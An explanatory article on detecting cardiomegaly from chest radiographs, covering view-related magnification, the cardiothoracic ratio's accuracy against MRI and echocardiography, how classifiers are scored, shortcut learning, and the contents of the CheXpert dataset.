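# Cardiomegaly classification from chest radiographs and the CheXpert benchmark

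## Chest radiographs, enlarged hearts and how a classifier is scored

Cardiomegaly is enlargement of the heart. On a chest radiograph (X-ray), it appears as a heart outline that is too wide for the chest. Detecting it has become a common task for medical AI, in which a program estimates from a radiograph the probability that the heart is enlarged. Much of this work uses CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest radiographs from Stanford Hospital. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released it as a benchmark, a shared test on which developers can compare their models. Software labelled the images from radiologists' written reports, and cardiomegaly is one of the 14 labels. A program with a good cardiomegaly score on CheXpert may recognise enlarged hearts and continue to do so in other hospitals, or it may only have learned what tends to accompany that label in Stanford's files.

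### The image and its three views

To make a radiograph, an X-ray tube sends a short burst of radiation through the body and onto a detector. *Chest X-ray* (2024), a patient guide reviewed by two American radiology societies, explains that dense bone absorbs much of the radiation and appears white, while soft tissue appears grey and air appears black. The heart is muscle and blood, so it makes a pale shape between two dark lungs. That shape is a flat shadow, and anything of similar density that lies against the heart merges with it.

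The views are named for the path of the beam. In a posteroanterior (PA) view, the X-rays enter through the patient's back and leave through the front. The patient stands with the chest against the detector and hands on hips, which moves the shoulder blades clear of the lungs. For a lateral view, the patient turns side-on and raises both arms. In the American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Chest Radiography*, the standard examination is an upright PA view and a left lateral view, each taken on a full breath in. The lateral view helps show how deep an abnormality lies, although King's College London's teaching page *Radiographic views* describes it as used less and less.

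Patients who are too ill to stand usually get an anteroposterior (AP) view instead. The beam enters through the front of the body, and the detector sits behind the back. A technologist often wheels a portable machine to the bed. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography* lists among its indications patients who are critically ill, on life-support devices or unsafe to move. The AP view itself is therefore a hint that the patient is very sick, and the image will often contain tubes and wires.

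An AP view also makes the heart look bigger. The heart sits towards the front of the chest, so it is further from the detector in this view and its shadow spreads more. The X-ray source is also often closer, which makes the beam more divergent. The American College of Radiology asks for at least 72 inches (183 cm) between source and detector in routine upright views but allows 40 inches (102 cm) when necessary.

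By similar triangles, magnification equals the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to heart. For example, a heart 13 cm wide might have its widest part 8 cm from the detector in a PA view and 16 cm from it in an AP view (these depths are only illustrative). With the source 183 cm from the detector, the PA shadow is 183/175 × 13, or about 13.6 cm wide. An AP view at the same distance gives 14.2 cm, and an AP view at 102 cm gives 15.4 cm, nearly 2 cm wider than the PA shadow.

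Radiologists allow for this when reading AP views. *Chest X-ray Quality*, from the British teaching site Radiology Masterclass, advises readers never to call a heart enlarged on an AP view, but to accept a normal-looking heart as normal, because the view can make a heart look larger than it is but not smaller. The site gives the example of a patient radiographed twice. On the first image, an AP view taken with a mobile unit in the resuscitation room, the heart took up about half the width of the chest, which would be borderline on a PA view. A repeat radiograph, taken as a PA view, showed a clearly normal heart.

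The first of those pictures carried the words "AP SITTING". Such lettering is routine, as the American College of Radiology wants every image permanently marked with the patient's position and with the right or left side. A radiologist reads the words and allows for the heart looking larger than it is. A program that takes in the whole image receives the lettering as bright pixels, and may not use them to make the same correction.

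### A sign with many causes

An enlarged heart is a sign of another condition rather than a disease itself, according to the Mayo Clinic. The usual radiographic criterion is that the heart is at least half as wide as the chest on a PA view, which is a cardiothoracic ratio of at least 50%.

Many conditions can enlarge the heart. The chapter on cardiomegaly in StatPearls, an online medical reference, lists coronary artery disease as the most common cause. High blood pressure and faulty valves make the heart pump against extra load, which thickens its walls or stretches its chambers. Diseases of the heart muscle itself (cardiomyopathies) have the same effect. Some are inherited, and others are caused by viruses, alcohol or chemotherapy. Anaemia and an overactive thyroid can enlarge a previously healthy heart by forcing it to pump more blood. Some causes are harmless. Pregnancy can enlarge the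 heart temporarily. Years of endurance training can also enlarge it, usually without any need for treatment.

The heart's outline can also look enlarged when the heart is not. Fluid in the sac around the heart widens the shadow, and so does a thick pad of fat or a tumour at the front of the chest. A radiograph taken after breathing out can also mislead, as can an AP view. Sources disagree about how to classify some of these causes. The Mayo Clinic includes fluid and fat around the heart among conditions associated with an enlarged heart, whereas StatPearls treats both as conditions to tell apart from it. The shadow is wide either way, but the disagreement matters when interpreting a "cardiomegaly" label, because the label describes the outline, which is only indirect evidence about the heart.

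Doctors therefore follow up the sign with more tests. The natural next one is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound that shows the size of each chamber, how well the heart pumps and whether the valves work. An electrocardiogram and blood tests can help find the cause, and magnetic resonance imaging measures the chambers more precisely. Follow-up matters because many people with enlarged hearts have no symptoms, while the conditions behind the enlargement can be grave. About half of people diagnosed with heart failure die within five years, according to StatPearls. At best, a program that flags cardiomegaly identifies people who should have another test.

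### From a probability to a yes or no

An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each finding. Developers train it by running large numbers of labelled images through a network of adjustable weights and repeatedly changing the weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels. In the CheXpert task, the classifier returns 14 probabilities per examination, which might be 0.83 for cardiomegaly, 0.64 for fluid around the lungs, 0.02 for a fracture and so on. The probabilities need not add up to 1 because a patient can have several findings at once.

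A probability of 0.83 does not order an echocardiogram. Somebody has to choose a threshold, a value at or above which the output counts as "yes". Software often defaults to 0.5, for no medical reason. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should come from the consequences of being wrong. Let B be the benefit of sending a patient with an enlarged heart for an echocardiogram, and H the harm (cost, time, worry) of sending a patient without one. If the probability of enlargement is p, the referral does more good than harm when

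p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p / (1 − p) > H / B.

If a clinic would accept four unnecessary echocardiograms to find one enlarged heart, its H/B is 1/4 and its threshold is 0.2. Clinicians can reasonably disagree about where to set the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The usual threshold is 10%, but the thresholds that clinicians from different countries considered acceptable ranged from 5% to 40%. This reasoning also assumes that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, so that about one in five patients who score 0.2 has the condition. A classifier can rank patients well without being calibrated.

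Once a threshold is set, each patient falls into one of four groups, depending on whether they have the finding and whether the classifier flags them. Three ratios describe the result. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the finding whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the finding whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the finding. With a lower threshold, the classifier flags more enlarged hearts but also more normal ones, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

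Suppose we run a classifier with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80 on 1,000 studies (examinations with one or more images each), and 12% of the studies show cardiomegaly. That is close to the 12.26% of CheXpert training studies labeled positive for it.

| | Heart enlarged | Heart not enlarged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier says yes | 96 | 176 | 272 |
| Classifier says no | 24 | 704 | 728 |
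| All | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The classifier finds 96 of the 120 enlarged hearts and misses 24. It also raises false alarms for 176 of the 880 patients without an enlarged heart. Although it is right for 80% of patients in each group, its false alarms outnumber its correct ones because far more patients don't have an enlarged heart. Of its 272 alarms, 96 are correct, a positive predictive value of about 35%. Its negative results are much more reliable, with 704 of 728 correct.

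The 35% belongs to this mix of patients as much as to the classifier. Writing π for the prevalence, the share of patients who have the finding,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

If only 2% of patients had enlarged hearts, as might happen among healthy people at a routine check, fewer than 8% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. Better tests also have lower positive predictive values when the disease is rarer. StatPearls' *Diagnostic Testing Accuracy* gives the example of a blood test with a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 90.6%. Among 1,000 people, 384 of whom have the disease, its positive predictive value is 86.4%. In a population where 12% have the disease, that would drop to about 58%. A predictive value measured in one hospital is therefore a poor guide to the value in another, even if sensitivity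 and specificity stay the same, which they may not.

### What AUROC measures

All of these ratios depend on the threshold, so it is hard to compare classifiers that use different ones. Researchers usually get around this by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is the AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC. A classifier that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

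The area also equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patient with the finding higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with enlarged hearts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients with normal hearts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each enlarged heart with each normal one gives six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three normal scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83.

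The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 leaves it unchanged, although at any sensible threshold the classifier would then call every heart normal. Van Calster and colleagues make this point with their ovarian model. They also defend the AUROC against the common complaint that it misleads when a finding is rare. In their view, it properly shows how well the scores separate patients with the finding from those without it. But it ignores the consequences of mistakes, so they hold that no AUROC is high enough to make a model useful by itself. They want it reported with a calibration check and a measure of clinical benefit.

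The imaginary classifier in the table has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without cardiomegaly, its AUROC is about 0.88. That would look respectable in a paper, even though nearly two-thirds of the classifier's positive results are wrong.

### Artefacts and shortcuts

AUROC also does not measure how a classifier arrives at its ranking. Besides anatomy, radiographs contain lettering, tubes and wires, and their brightness varies from one machine to another. Here, an artefact is any feature of the image other than the finding itself. Most artefacts are harmless. An artefact becomes a problem when it appears more often with the finding than without it, because training does not favour the heart's outline over other features that predict the label. An artefact that the classifier relies on in place of the evidence is called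 a shortcut.

A classifier could use implanted defibrillators as a shortcut for detecting enlarged hearts. These devices deliver a shock when the heart falls into a dangerous rhythm, and doctors place them in patients whose hearts pump very weakly, many of whom also have enlarged hearts. On a radiograph, the device is a bright metal box below the collarbone with a wire running to the heart, which is far easier to pick out than a borderline heart outline. In CheXpert, 56.4% of the training studies carry the label for support devices, which covers tubes and lines as well as pacemakers. A classifier that had learned to associate the metal box with a large heart would often be right at the hospital where it was trained. Test images from the same hospital would show the same association, so the shortcut would raise the AUROC there. But the classifier would miss patients whose hearts had enlarged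 before they received a device, and these patients have the most to gain from an early warning.

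## Measuring heart size on a radiograph, and how well it reflects the heart

A classifier that doesn't rely on shortcuts has to judge the heart's size from its outline. Doctors have measured that outline in much the same way for more than a century, and researchers can now use newer scans to check how closely it reflects the heart's actual size.

### The cardiothoracic ratio

The usual measure of heart size on a radiograph is the cardiothoracic ratio (CTR), which Danzer described in 1919. Matusik, Popiela and Matusik (2025) set out his method in *Novel Indexes in the Assessment of Cardiac Enlargement Using Chest Radiography*. The reader draws a vertical line down the middle of the chest and measures the greatest distance from it to the heart's right edge and to its left edge. The two edge points can be at different heights. The reader then adds the distances and divides the sum by the greatest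 horizontal distance between the inner edges of the ribs. If the heart reaches 4.5 cm to one side of the midline and 9 cm to the other, in a chest 28 cm wide, the ratio is 13.5/28, or 0.48.

Truszkiewicz, Poręba and Gać (2021), in *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine*, give 0.42 to 0.50 as the normal range for the cardiothoracic ratio. Sources agree less on how to grade enlargement. *Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation and Cardiomegaly Detection using Deep Learning Approach* (2020) counts 0.50 to 0.55 as mild cardiomegaly. Brakohiapa, Botwe and colleagues (2017), in *Radiographic determination of cardiomegaly using cardiothoracic ratio and transverse cardiac diameter*, quote a radiology manual in which mild cardiomegaly begins at 0.45.

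The transverse cardiac diameter, the numerator of the ratio, is a simpler measure. Matusik and colleagues give the usual limits on a PA view as 155 mm for men and 145 mm for women, though Brakohiapa and colleagues found textbooks with limits as low as 135 and 125 mm and as high as 160 and 150 mm. Growth of 1.5 to 2 cm between radiographs taken a short time apart also suggests disease. The diameter alone does not account for body size, which is why the ratio divides it by chest width. However, this division can make a normal heart look enlarged in a patient with a narrow chest.

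### Why an AP view raises the ratio

An AP view magnifies the chest as well as the heart, so part of the effect cancels out in the ratio. Let D be the distance from source to detector, h the distance from the widest part of the heart to the detector, and c the same distance for the widest part of the chest. The magnification is then D/(D − h) for the heart and D/(D − c) for the chest. Dividing one shadow by the other removes the D on top:

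measured ratio = true ratio × (D − c) / (D − h).

The measured ratio is therefore too low when the heart is closer to the detector than the widest part of the chest is, and too high when the heart is further away. In a hypothetical example, a heart 13.5 cm wide sits in a chest 28 cm wide. The widest part of the chest is 11 cm from the detector in both views, while the heart is 8 cm from the detector in a PA view and 15 cm in an AP view.

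| | Heart width | Chest width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True size | 13.5 cm | 28.0 cm | 0.482 |
| PA, source at 180 cm | 14.1 cm | 29.8 cm | 0.474 |
| AP, source at 180 cm | 14.7 cm | 29.8 cm | 0.494 |
| AP, source at 100 cm | 15.9 cm | 31.5 cm | 0.505 |

The same heart has a normal cardiothoracic ratio on the PA view and one just above the cutoff on the bedside AP view. About two-thirds of the increase comes from turning the patient around and the rest from the shorter distance to the X-ray source. Magnification affects the heart's transverse diameter more than the ratio, because the chest width used in the ratio is also magnified. The diameter increases from 14.1 to 15.9 cm, which is above the limit for a man.

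Another problem with bedside radiographs is that very ill patients often cannot take a full breath or hold it. Truszkiewicz and colleagues cite a computed tomography (CT) study in which the ratio was significantly higher after breathing out than after breathing in. Simkus, Gutierrez Gimeno and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs*, add that lying flat makes the heart look larger than it is.

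One remedy is a higher cut-off for AP views. Kabala and Wilde proposed a ratio above 0.55 together with a heart width above 165 mm in men or 150 mm in women, and reported a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 96%. But Truszkiewicz and colleagues point out that Kabala and Wilde chose patients whose histories and radiographs already suggested heart failure, and did not check the results against echocardiography. Another group proposed a formula for correcting the AP ratio, but it needs an earlier PA radiograph of the same patient. In a test on 35 people, its sensitivity was 61% and its specificity 54%, which is little better than guessing. Truszkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the ratio should be used only on PA views. The American College of Radiology's *Cardiomegaly Detection*, a specification for AI tools, nevertheless sets a single cut-off of 0.5 for both views, so a tool that follows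 it would classify the patient in the table differently on each view.

### Build, age and sex

The cardiothoracic ratio divides the heart's width by the chest's width, so it can change even when the heart does not. Matusik and colleagues note that chronic obstructive lung disease expands the lungs and so lowers the ratio. In old age, the rib cage can become narrower and bell-shaped, which raises the ratio.

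Two studies from Ghana show that the cardiothoracic ratio varies with age and sex. Both used PA radiographs of adults examined for a job, a visa or a university place, or as a routine check. *Gender and Age Differences in Cardiac Size Parameters of Ghanaian Adults* (2021), by Brakohiapa, Botwe and Sarkodie, covered 2,004 people with no history of high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease. Men and women in their twenties had the same average ratio, 0.459. Among people in their sixties, the average was 0.470 for men and 0.499 for women. Women in their sixties had hearts 1.4 cm wider than women in their twenties (13.6 cm against 12.2 cm), but chests only 0.8 cm wider.

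If the ratios of women in their sixties follow a bell curve, nearly half would exceed 0.50. The true averages may be higher, because the researchers left out anyone with a ratio above 0.55. In the earlier sample of 1,047 people, Brakohiapa and colleagues reported average ratios of 0.509 for women aged 41 to 60 and 0.517 for older women, so the typical woman over 40 would have counted as having cardiomegaly. Neither team examined the hearts by another method, so some of these women may have had undiagnosed heart disease, although it seems unlikely that half of them did.

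Some textbooks allow a cardiothoracic ratio of up to 0.55 in Black and Asian patients and 0.60 in elderly patients. The Ghanaian data cannot show where the limit should be without a separate measurement of the heart.

### Comparison with MRI

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows the heart in a stack of slices, from which software and a radiologist can work out the volume of each chamber. Simkus and colleagues compared MRI with the cardiothoracic ratio in 309 adults at a heart and chest hospital in Liverpool. Each had a PA radiograph and a cardiac MRI scan within a month of each other. They excluded patients if fluid or diseased lung hid the borders of the heart.

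Two radiologists who measured the same 30 radiographs agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement). The ratio is therefore easy to measure consistently, but it doesn't track heart volume very well. Its correlation with the total volume of the heart, adjusted for body size, was 0.41 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.37 for the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, and 0.17 for the right ventricle. With a cut-off of 0.51, the ratio performed as follows.

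| Finding on MRI | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged left ventricle | 53.4% (79 of 148) | 77.6% (125 of 161) | 0.704 |
| Heavy left ventricle | 57.1% (40 of 70) | 68.6% (164 of 239) | 0.665 |
| Enlarged right ventricle | 67.9% (36 of 53) | 69.1% (177 of 256) | 0.719 |

Of the 115 patients with a raised ratio, 79 had an enlarged left ventricle. So did 69 of the 194 patients with a normal ratio, more than a third. Anatomy explains some of these misses. The right ventricle lies behind the breastbone and does not reach the left edge of the outline until it is very large. An enlarging left ventricle can also rotate the heart so that the outline gets no wider.

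Simkus and colleagues advise against basing decisions on ratios between 0.45 and 0.55. They think lower ratios probably mean a normal heart and higher ones an enlarged chamber. The range is wide enough to include the average ratio of every age group in the Ghanaian studies. Doctors had referred all the Liverpool patients for a cardiac MRI scan, and only 25 had a normal result or were there for screening. These patients were not typical of people who have chest radiographs, so the sensitivity and specificity could be different in a general clinic.

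Other measures of the heart's outline might work better than the cardiothoracic ratio. Matusik and colleagues tested five new indexes against MRI in 54 patients in Kraków, 34 of whom had heart failure. The basic spherical index, which describes the shape of the outline, performed best. At a cut-off of 137.5, it detected 17 of the 20 enlarged left ventricles (a sensitivity of 85.0%) and correctly ruled out enlargement in 28 of the other 34 patients (a specificity of 82.4%). Adding the transverse diameter raised sensitivity to 90% but lowered specificity to 64.7%. For thickened heart muscle, the diameter alone had a sensitivity of 66.7%, higher than the cardiothoracic ratio's, but the ratio had a specificity close to 100%. These results are promising but rest on very few patients. The 95% confidence interval for the 85.0% sensitivity runs from 62.1% to 96.8%, and the new index still needs to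 be tested on patients from elsewhere.

Some defend the ratio because it helps predict outcomes such as death. Truszkiewicz and colleagues cite a study of almost 3,500 people on dialysis in which a higher ratio was associated with a higher risk of death. In chronic heart failure, a ratio above 0.5 is associated with more deaths and hospital admissions. Simkus and colleagues mention a study of patients with angina in which risk differed even within the normal range. Patients with ratios of 0.42 to 0.49 had a higher risk of death or a major coronary event than those with ratios below 0.42. However, a ratio that helps judge risk in patients with known disease may still be a poor way to find out who has an enlarged heart.

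### Comparison with echocardiography

Comparisons with echocardiography often show the opposite pattern of errors. A review that Simkus and colleagues cite put the ratio's sensitivity for an enlarged left ventricle at 83.3% and its specificity at 45.4%. A pooled analysis of 371 adults, which Matusik and colleagues quote, gave 86.2% and 25.2%. On those figures, the ratio correctly identifies most enlarged hearts but also misclassifies most normal ones as enlarged. Patients and definitions differ too much between studies for a single sensitivity and specificity to describe the test.

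The choice of cut-off adds to the instability. Truszkiewicz, Macek and colleagues (2022) compared the ratio with echocardiography in 96 cardiology patients in *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio as a Potential Marker of Left Ventricular Hypertrophy*. They report a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 82.7% for a ratio above 0.49, but the two figures seem to be swapped. The 93.3% matches 14 of the 15 patients without hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), and the 82.7% matches 67 of the 81 with it. By that count, 68 patients had a ratio above 0.49, but only 29 had one above 0.50. Raising the cut-off from 0.49 to 0.50, a difference of less than 3 mm in heart width for a 28 cm chest, would change the result for 39 of the 96 patients. The study also defined hypertrophy broadly, including 47 patients whose heart walls were thick relative to the chamber but whose total muscle mass was normal.

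In *Predictors of echocardiographic abnormalities in asymptomatic individuals with increased cardiothoracic ratio*, Wattanawongwon, Winijkul and colleagues (2026) studied 452 people without symptoms, the group that matters for screening, at a hospital in Bangkok. All had a ratio of at least 0.5 on a PA view at a routine check-up and an echocardiogram within six months of the radiograph. The echocardiogram showed a structural abnormality in 238 of them (52.7%). The most common was an enlarged left atrium, the chamber that feeds the left ventricle, in 189 people. Only 27 had an enlarged left ventricle, 21 had moderate or severe valve disease and 7 had a left ventricle that pumped poorly.

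About half of the raised ratios were accompanied by an abnormality, mostly not one that needs urgent treatment. The proportion may be lower in general screening, because cardiologists chose who had an echocardiogram and presumably picked the people they were more worried about. Everyone in the study had a raised ratio, so sensitivity and specificity cannot be calculated from it.

A higher ratio did not help identify the abnormal hearts. Of the 23 people with a ratio of at least 0.6, 13 (57%) had an abnormality, compared with 52% of the rest. Age over 65, high blood pressure and signs of thickened heart muscle on an electrocardiogram were better indicators. About three-quarters of the participants were women, and the median age was 64. This is consistent with the Ghanaian averages, which suggest that a fixed cut-off of 0.5 picks out older women.

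### Measuring the ratio automatically

Software can do the measuring, usually by segmentation, in which a neural network labels each pixel as heart, lung or neither. The pixels labelled as heart form a region called the heart mask, and those labelled as lung form the lung mask. The program measures the horizontal distance between the leftmost and rightmost points of each mask, then divides the heart width by the lung width. A doctor can draw both lines on the image and see at once whether they are in the right place. *Evaluation of the feasibility of explainable computer-aided detection of cardiomegaly* makes this the main argument for measurement over classifiers that go straight from image to answer, since their reasoning is hidden.

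Developers usually score a mask by its overlap with a hand-drawn one, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. The network in *Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation and Cardiomegaly Detection using Deep Learning Approach* scored 0.919 for the heart and 0.963 for the lungs. Even with scores this good, the cardiothoracic ratio can be wrong because it depends only on the masks' outermost points. A small stray patch beside the heart barely changes the overlap but can make the heart measure much too wide. In a chest 28 cm wide, a 6 mm error in heart width is enough to raise the ratio from 0.48 to 0.50. Programs therefore clean up the masks before measuring them, for example by keeping only the largest connected region as the heart.

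A newer method locates the measuring points directly. In *Semantic Landmark Detection in Chest Radiographs*, Seibold, Havemann and colleagues (November 2026) published a set of 132 named landmarks, each with a geometric rule that places it on a mask. They applied the rules to masks derived from CT scans and trained a network on the resulting points. They then computed the CTR on radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, another public collection with radiology reports, once by applying the rules to masks predicted by an existing segmentation model and once with the landmarks their own network found.

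| | PA views | AP views |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on predicted masks | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Learned landmarks | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The figures are AUROCs for cardiomegaly as labelled from the reports. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratios, so the drop from 0.92 to 0.80 can't be explained by the AP view enlarging every ratio by the same factor, although that would produce many more false positives at a cut-off of 0.5. The rules must have scored lower for another reason, most likely poor masks. Seibold and colleagues counted every failed measurement as a wrong classification, and the learned landmarks scored 0.90 on the same AP images.

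Measurements from the learned landmarks are therefore more dependable on AP views, but they don't correct for magnification. A hospital that used them with one cut-off for all patients would still label too many hearts as enlarged on bedside images. It is also uncertain how accurately the landmarks locate the heart's edges, because the two readers who marked landmarks by hand on 50 images as a check did not mark the heart's borders.

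### A measurement against a classifier

Hasse, Leiser and Sunyaev, in *Informed Machine Learning for Cardiomegaly Detection in Chest X-Rays*, compared the cardiothoracic ratio with a trained classifier on frontal radiographs from CheXpert. To measure the ratio, they trained one network to outline hearts and another to outline lungs, and they counted a ratio of 0.5 or more as positive. For the classifier, they trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on CheXpert's cardiomegaly labels. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.763 for the ratio. At the 0.5 cut-off, the ratio had a sensitivity of 78.8% and a specificity of 53.8%, so it wrongly flagged nearly half of the patients without the finding.

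The ratio did much worse here than in the study by Seibold and colleagues. Hasse and colleagues blame their segmentation networks, which had few examples to learn from because the collection with heart outlines contained only 247 images. They also did not report PA and AP views separately. If the images included AP views, that would explain some of the false alarms. It would also lower the AUROC, because a normal heart on an AP view can have a higher ratio than a mildly enlarged one on a PA view. Grand Challenge's *CXR Cardiomegaly Detection*, a public tool that computes the ratio, addresses this problem by warning users that its developers trained it on PA views and not on bedside images.

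The classifier also had the advantage of learning from labels that record how Stanford's radiologists use the word "cardiomegaly", including any allowance they make for the view, whereas the ratio follows a fixed rule. It could also have used the view as a shortcut, since sicker patients get AP radiographs. Its higher score shows that it agrees more closely with the label, which could be because it assesses the heart better or because it uses something else in the image.

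Hasse and colleagues also tried combining the two. Cropping each image to a box around the lungs gave an AUROC of 0.852, practically the same as before. The classifier evidently does not rely on lettering in the corners of the image, though the crop leaves any wires over the heart in place. The best result, 0.859, came from using the ratio to order the training images, with clear cases before doubtful ones. Other programs, including language-model agents, can also use the measurement as a tool.

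### Labels from echocardiograms

On PA views, the cardiothoracic ratio reaches an AUROC of 0.92 or 0.93 against radiologists' reports but only about 0.70 against MRI. The figures come from different patients and are not strictly comparable, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A simpler explanation is that radiologists often write "cardiomegaly" when they mean a raised ratio, as Simkus and colleagues observe. The ratio would then predict the label well because it nearly defines the label. A classifier trained on such labels learns to recognise wide heart outlines, and it would have most of the ratio's weaknesses even if it matched the labels perfectly.

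Echocardiogram measurements can replace the label. Elias and Bhave (2024), in *CheXchoNet*, released 71,589 PA radiographs from 24,689 patients at Columbia University's medical center in New York, each paired with measurements from an echocardiogram taken within 12 months of the radiograph. The measurements are the inner diameter of the left ventricle and the thickness of two of its walls, all in centimetres. Researchers can set their own thresholds or train a model to predict the measurements directly. Elias and Bhave left out AP views so that a model could not treat a portable radiograph as a sign of heart disease.

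Bhave, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays*, trained a model on this collection. It uses the image and the patient's age and sex to estimate the three measurements and then the probability of two conditions. These are severe thickening of the left ventricle (a wall over 1.5 cm in men or 1.4 cm in women) and a dilated left ventricle (an inner diameter over 5.9 cm in men or 5.3 cm in women). For either condition, the model had an AUROC of 0.80. That is below the 0.850 that Hasse and colleagues' classifier reached on CheXpert, but the task is harder because the model has to predict the state of the heart rather than a radiologist's description of its shadow.

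The new labels can also be used to test radiologists, whose judgement is normally the reference standard. Fifteen radiologists marked cardiomegaly on 408 radiographs, as they would in routine practice. A third of the images came from patients with one of the two conditions. The radiologists' majority vote had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 73%. At the same specificity, the model's sensitivity was 71%. The model did better than each of the fifteen radiologists, but neither the model nor the majority vote performed strongly. In the full collection, 13.8% of radiographs are positive. At that prevalence, about 28% of the majority vote's positive readings would be correct, and about 30% of the model's.

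Bhave and colleagues argue that radiographic cardiomegaly predicts heart disease poorly and that no guideline says how to follow it up. Wattanawongwon and colleagues disagree on the second point, citing an American Society of Echocardiography recommendation that people with suspected heart disease, including those with cardiomegaly on a radiograph, should have an echocardiogram. Their concern is capacity, since Thailand's government hospitals had 197 cardiologists in 2021 and a label that is wrong about half the time uses up many appointments.

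Echocardiographic labels also have weaknesses. They exist only for patients who had an echocardiogram, which doctors mostly order when they already suspect a problem. The heart can also change in the months between the radiograph and the echocardiogram. Bhave and colleagues' second test hospital was Stanford, which supplied 8,003 radiographs from October 2002 to July 2017. Health Imaging's *Stanford researchers release large chest x-ray dataset to train AI models* gives the same dates for CheXpert, so some of the images may well be in both collections.

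CheXchoNet's measurements also cover only the left ventricle, so they don't train a model to detect an enlarged left atrium, which was seven times as common as an enlarged left ventricle among the people in Bangkok. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Cardiovascular Imaging*, a systematic review, describes a broader model by Ueda and colleagues that uses radiographs from several institutions to estimate how well the left ventricle pumps and to detect several kinds of valve disease.

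## What CheXpert contains and how its test sets were made

For nearly all patients in CheXpert, the cardiomegaly label comes from the wording of a radiologist's report. For the other 700, radiologists labeled the images in a new reading. The dataset contains no echocardiograms to check either kind of label against. Developers train classifiers on the report labels and usually test them against the new readings, so a classifier's score depends on how both sets of labels were made.

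### The collection

Irvin and colleagues took the images and reports from Stanford Hospital's records of inpatients and outpatients who had chest radiographs between October 2002 and July 2017. *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021) documents the dataset in a datasheet, a standard form describing a dataset's contents and origin. The dataset includes only examinations already graded as normal, known abnormality or emergent abnormality, and excludes images with information that could identify the patient. No patient appears in more than one of its three parts.

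| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 64,540 | 200 | 500 |
| Studies | 187,641 | 200 | 500 |
| Images | 223,414 | 234 | 668 |
| Frontal images | 191,027 | 202 | 518 |
| Source of labels | Software reading reports | Three radiologists | Five radiologists |

The frontal counts for training and validation come from *CheXpert chest radiograph dataset*, a catalogue entry by the Radiological Society of North America. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* (2026) gives 720 frontal images for the validation and test sets together, and subtracting the validation images leaves the test count. By these counts, about 14% of the training images are lateral views. They have the same label as the frontal image from the same study, because one report covers both.

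The data files mark each frontal image as AP or PA, but Garbin and colleagues do not give the number of each. More than half of the training studies show support devices, so bedside AP views are probably common.

Men account for 55.5% of the training patients and 59.4% of the images. Patients aged 45 to 64 appear in 37% of the images and those 65 or over in 44%, while only 769 images show patients under 19. Women 65 or over appear in 41,860 images, nearly one in five. Cardiothoracic ratios close to 0.50 are common in older women, so the training set should contain many hearts of borderline size.

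About 35% of patients have a single image, but 315 have more than 30 each. The 15% of patients with more than five images supply half of the training set. Garbin and colleagues warn that so many repeat images of the same patients make the training set less varied.

### Fourteen labels

To choose the labels, a radiologist reviewed 1,000 of the reports. Irvin and colleagues then selected findings that were common enough and medically relevant, using the Fleischner Society's glossary of chest imaging terms where possible.

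| Label | Meaning | Positive training studies |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | No abnormality in the report | 8.9% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Wide outline of the heart and central chest | 4.8% |
| Cardiomegaly | Enlarged heart | 12.3% |
| Lung lesion | A nodule, mass or similar spot | 3.7% |
| Lung opacity | Any abnormally pale area of lung | 49.4% |
| Edema | Excess fluid in the lung tissue | 26.1% |
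| Consolidation | Air spaces filled with fluid or other material | 6.8% |
| Pneumonia | Suspected lung infection | 2.4% |
| Atelectasis | Collapsed lung tissue | 15.6% |
| Pneumothorax | Air between lung and chest wall | 9.2% |
| Pleural effusion | Fluid between lung and chest wall | 40.3% |
| Pleural other | Other changes to the lining of the lung | 1.3% |
| Fracture | Recent or healed broken bone | 3.9% |
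| Support devices | Tubes, lines, pacemakers and the like | 56.4% |

Two of these labels, enlarged cardiomediastinum and cardiomegaly, concern the heart's outline. The cardiomediastinum is the heart together with the mediastinum, the central part of the chest that also holds the great vessels and the windpipe. An enlarged heart, a bulging aorta or a tumour can widen its outline. In CheXpert's hierarchy, enlarged cardiomediastinum is the parent of cardiomegaly, so a patient with an enlarged heart should have both labels.

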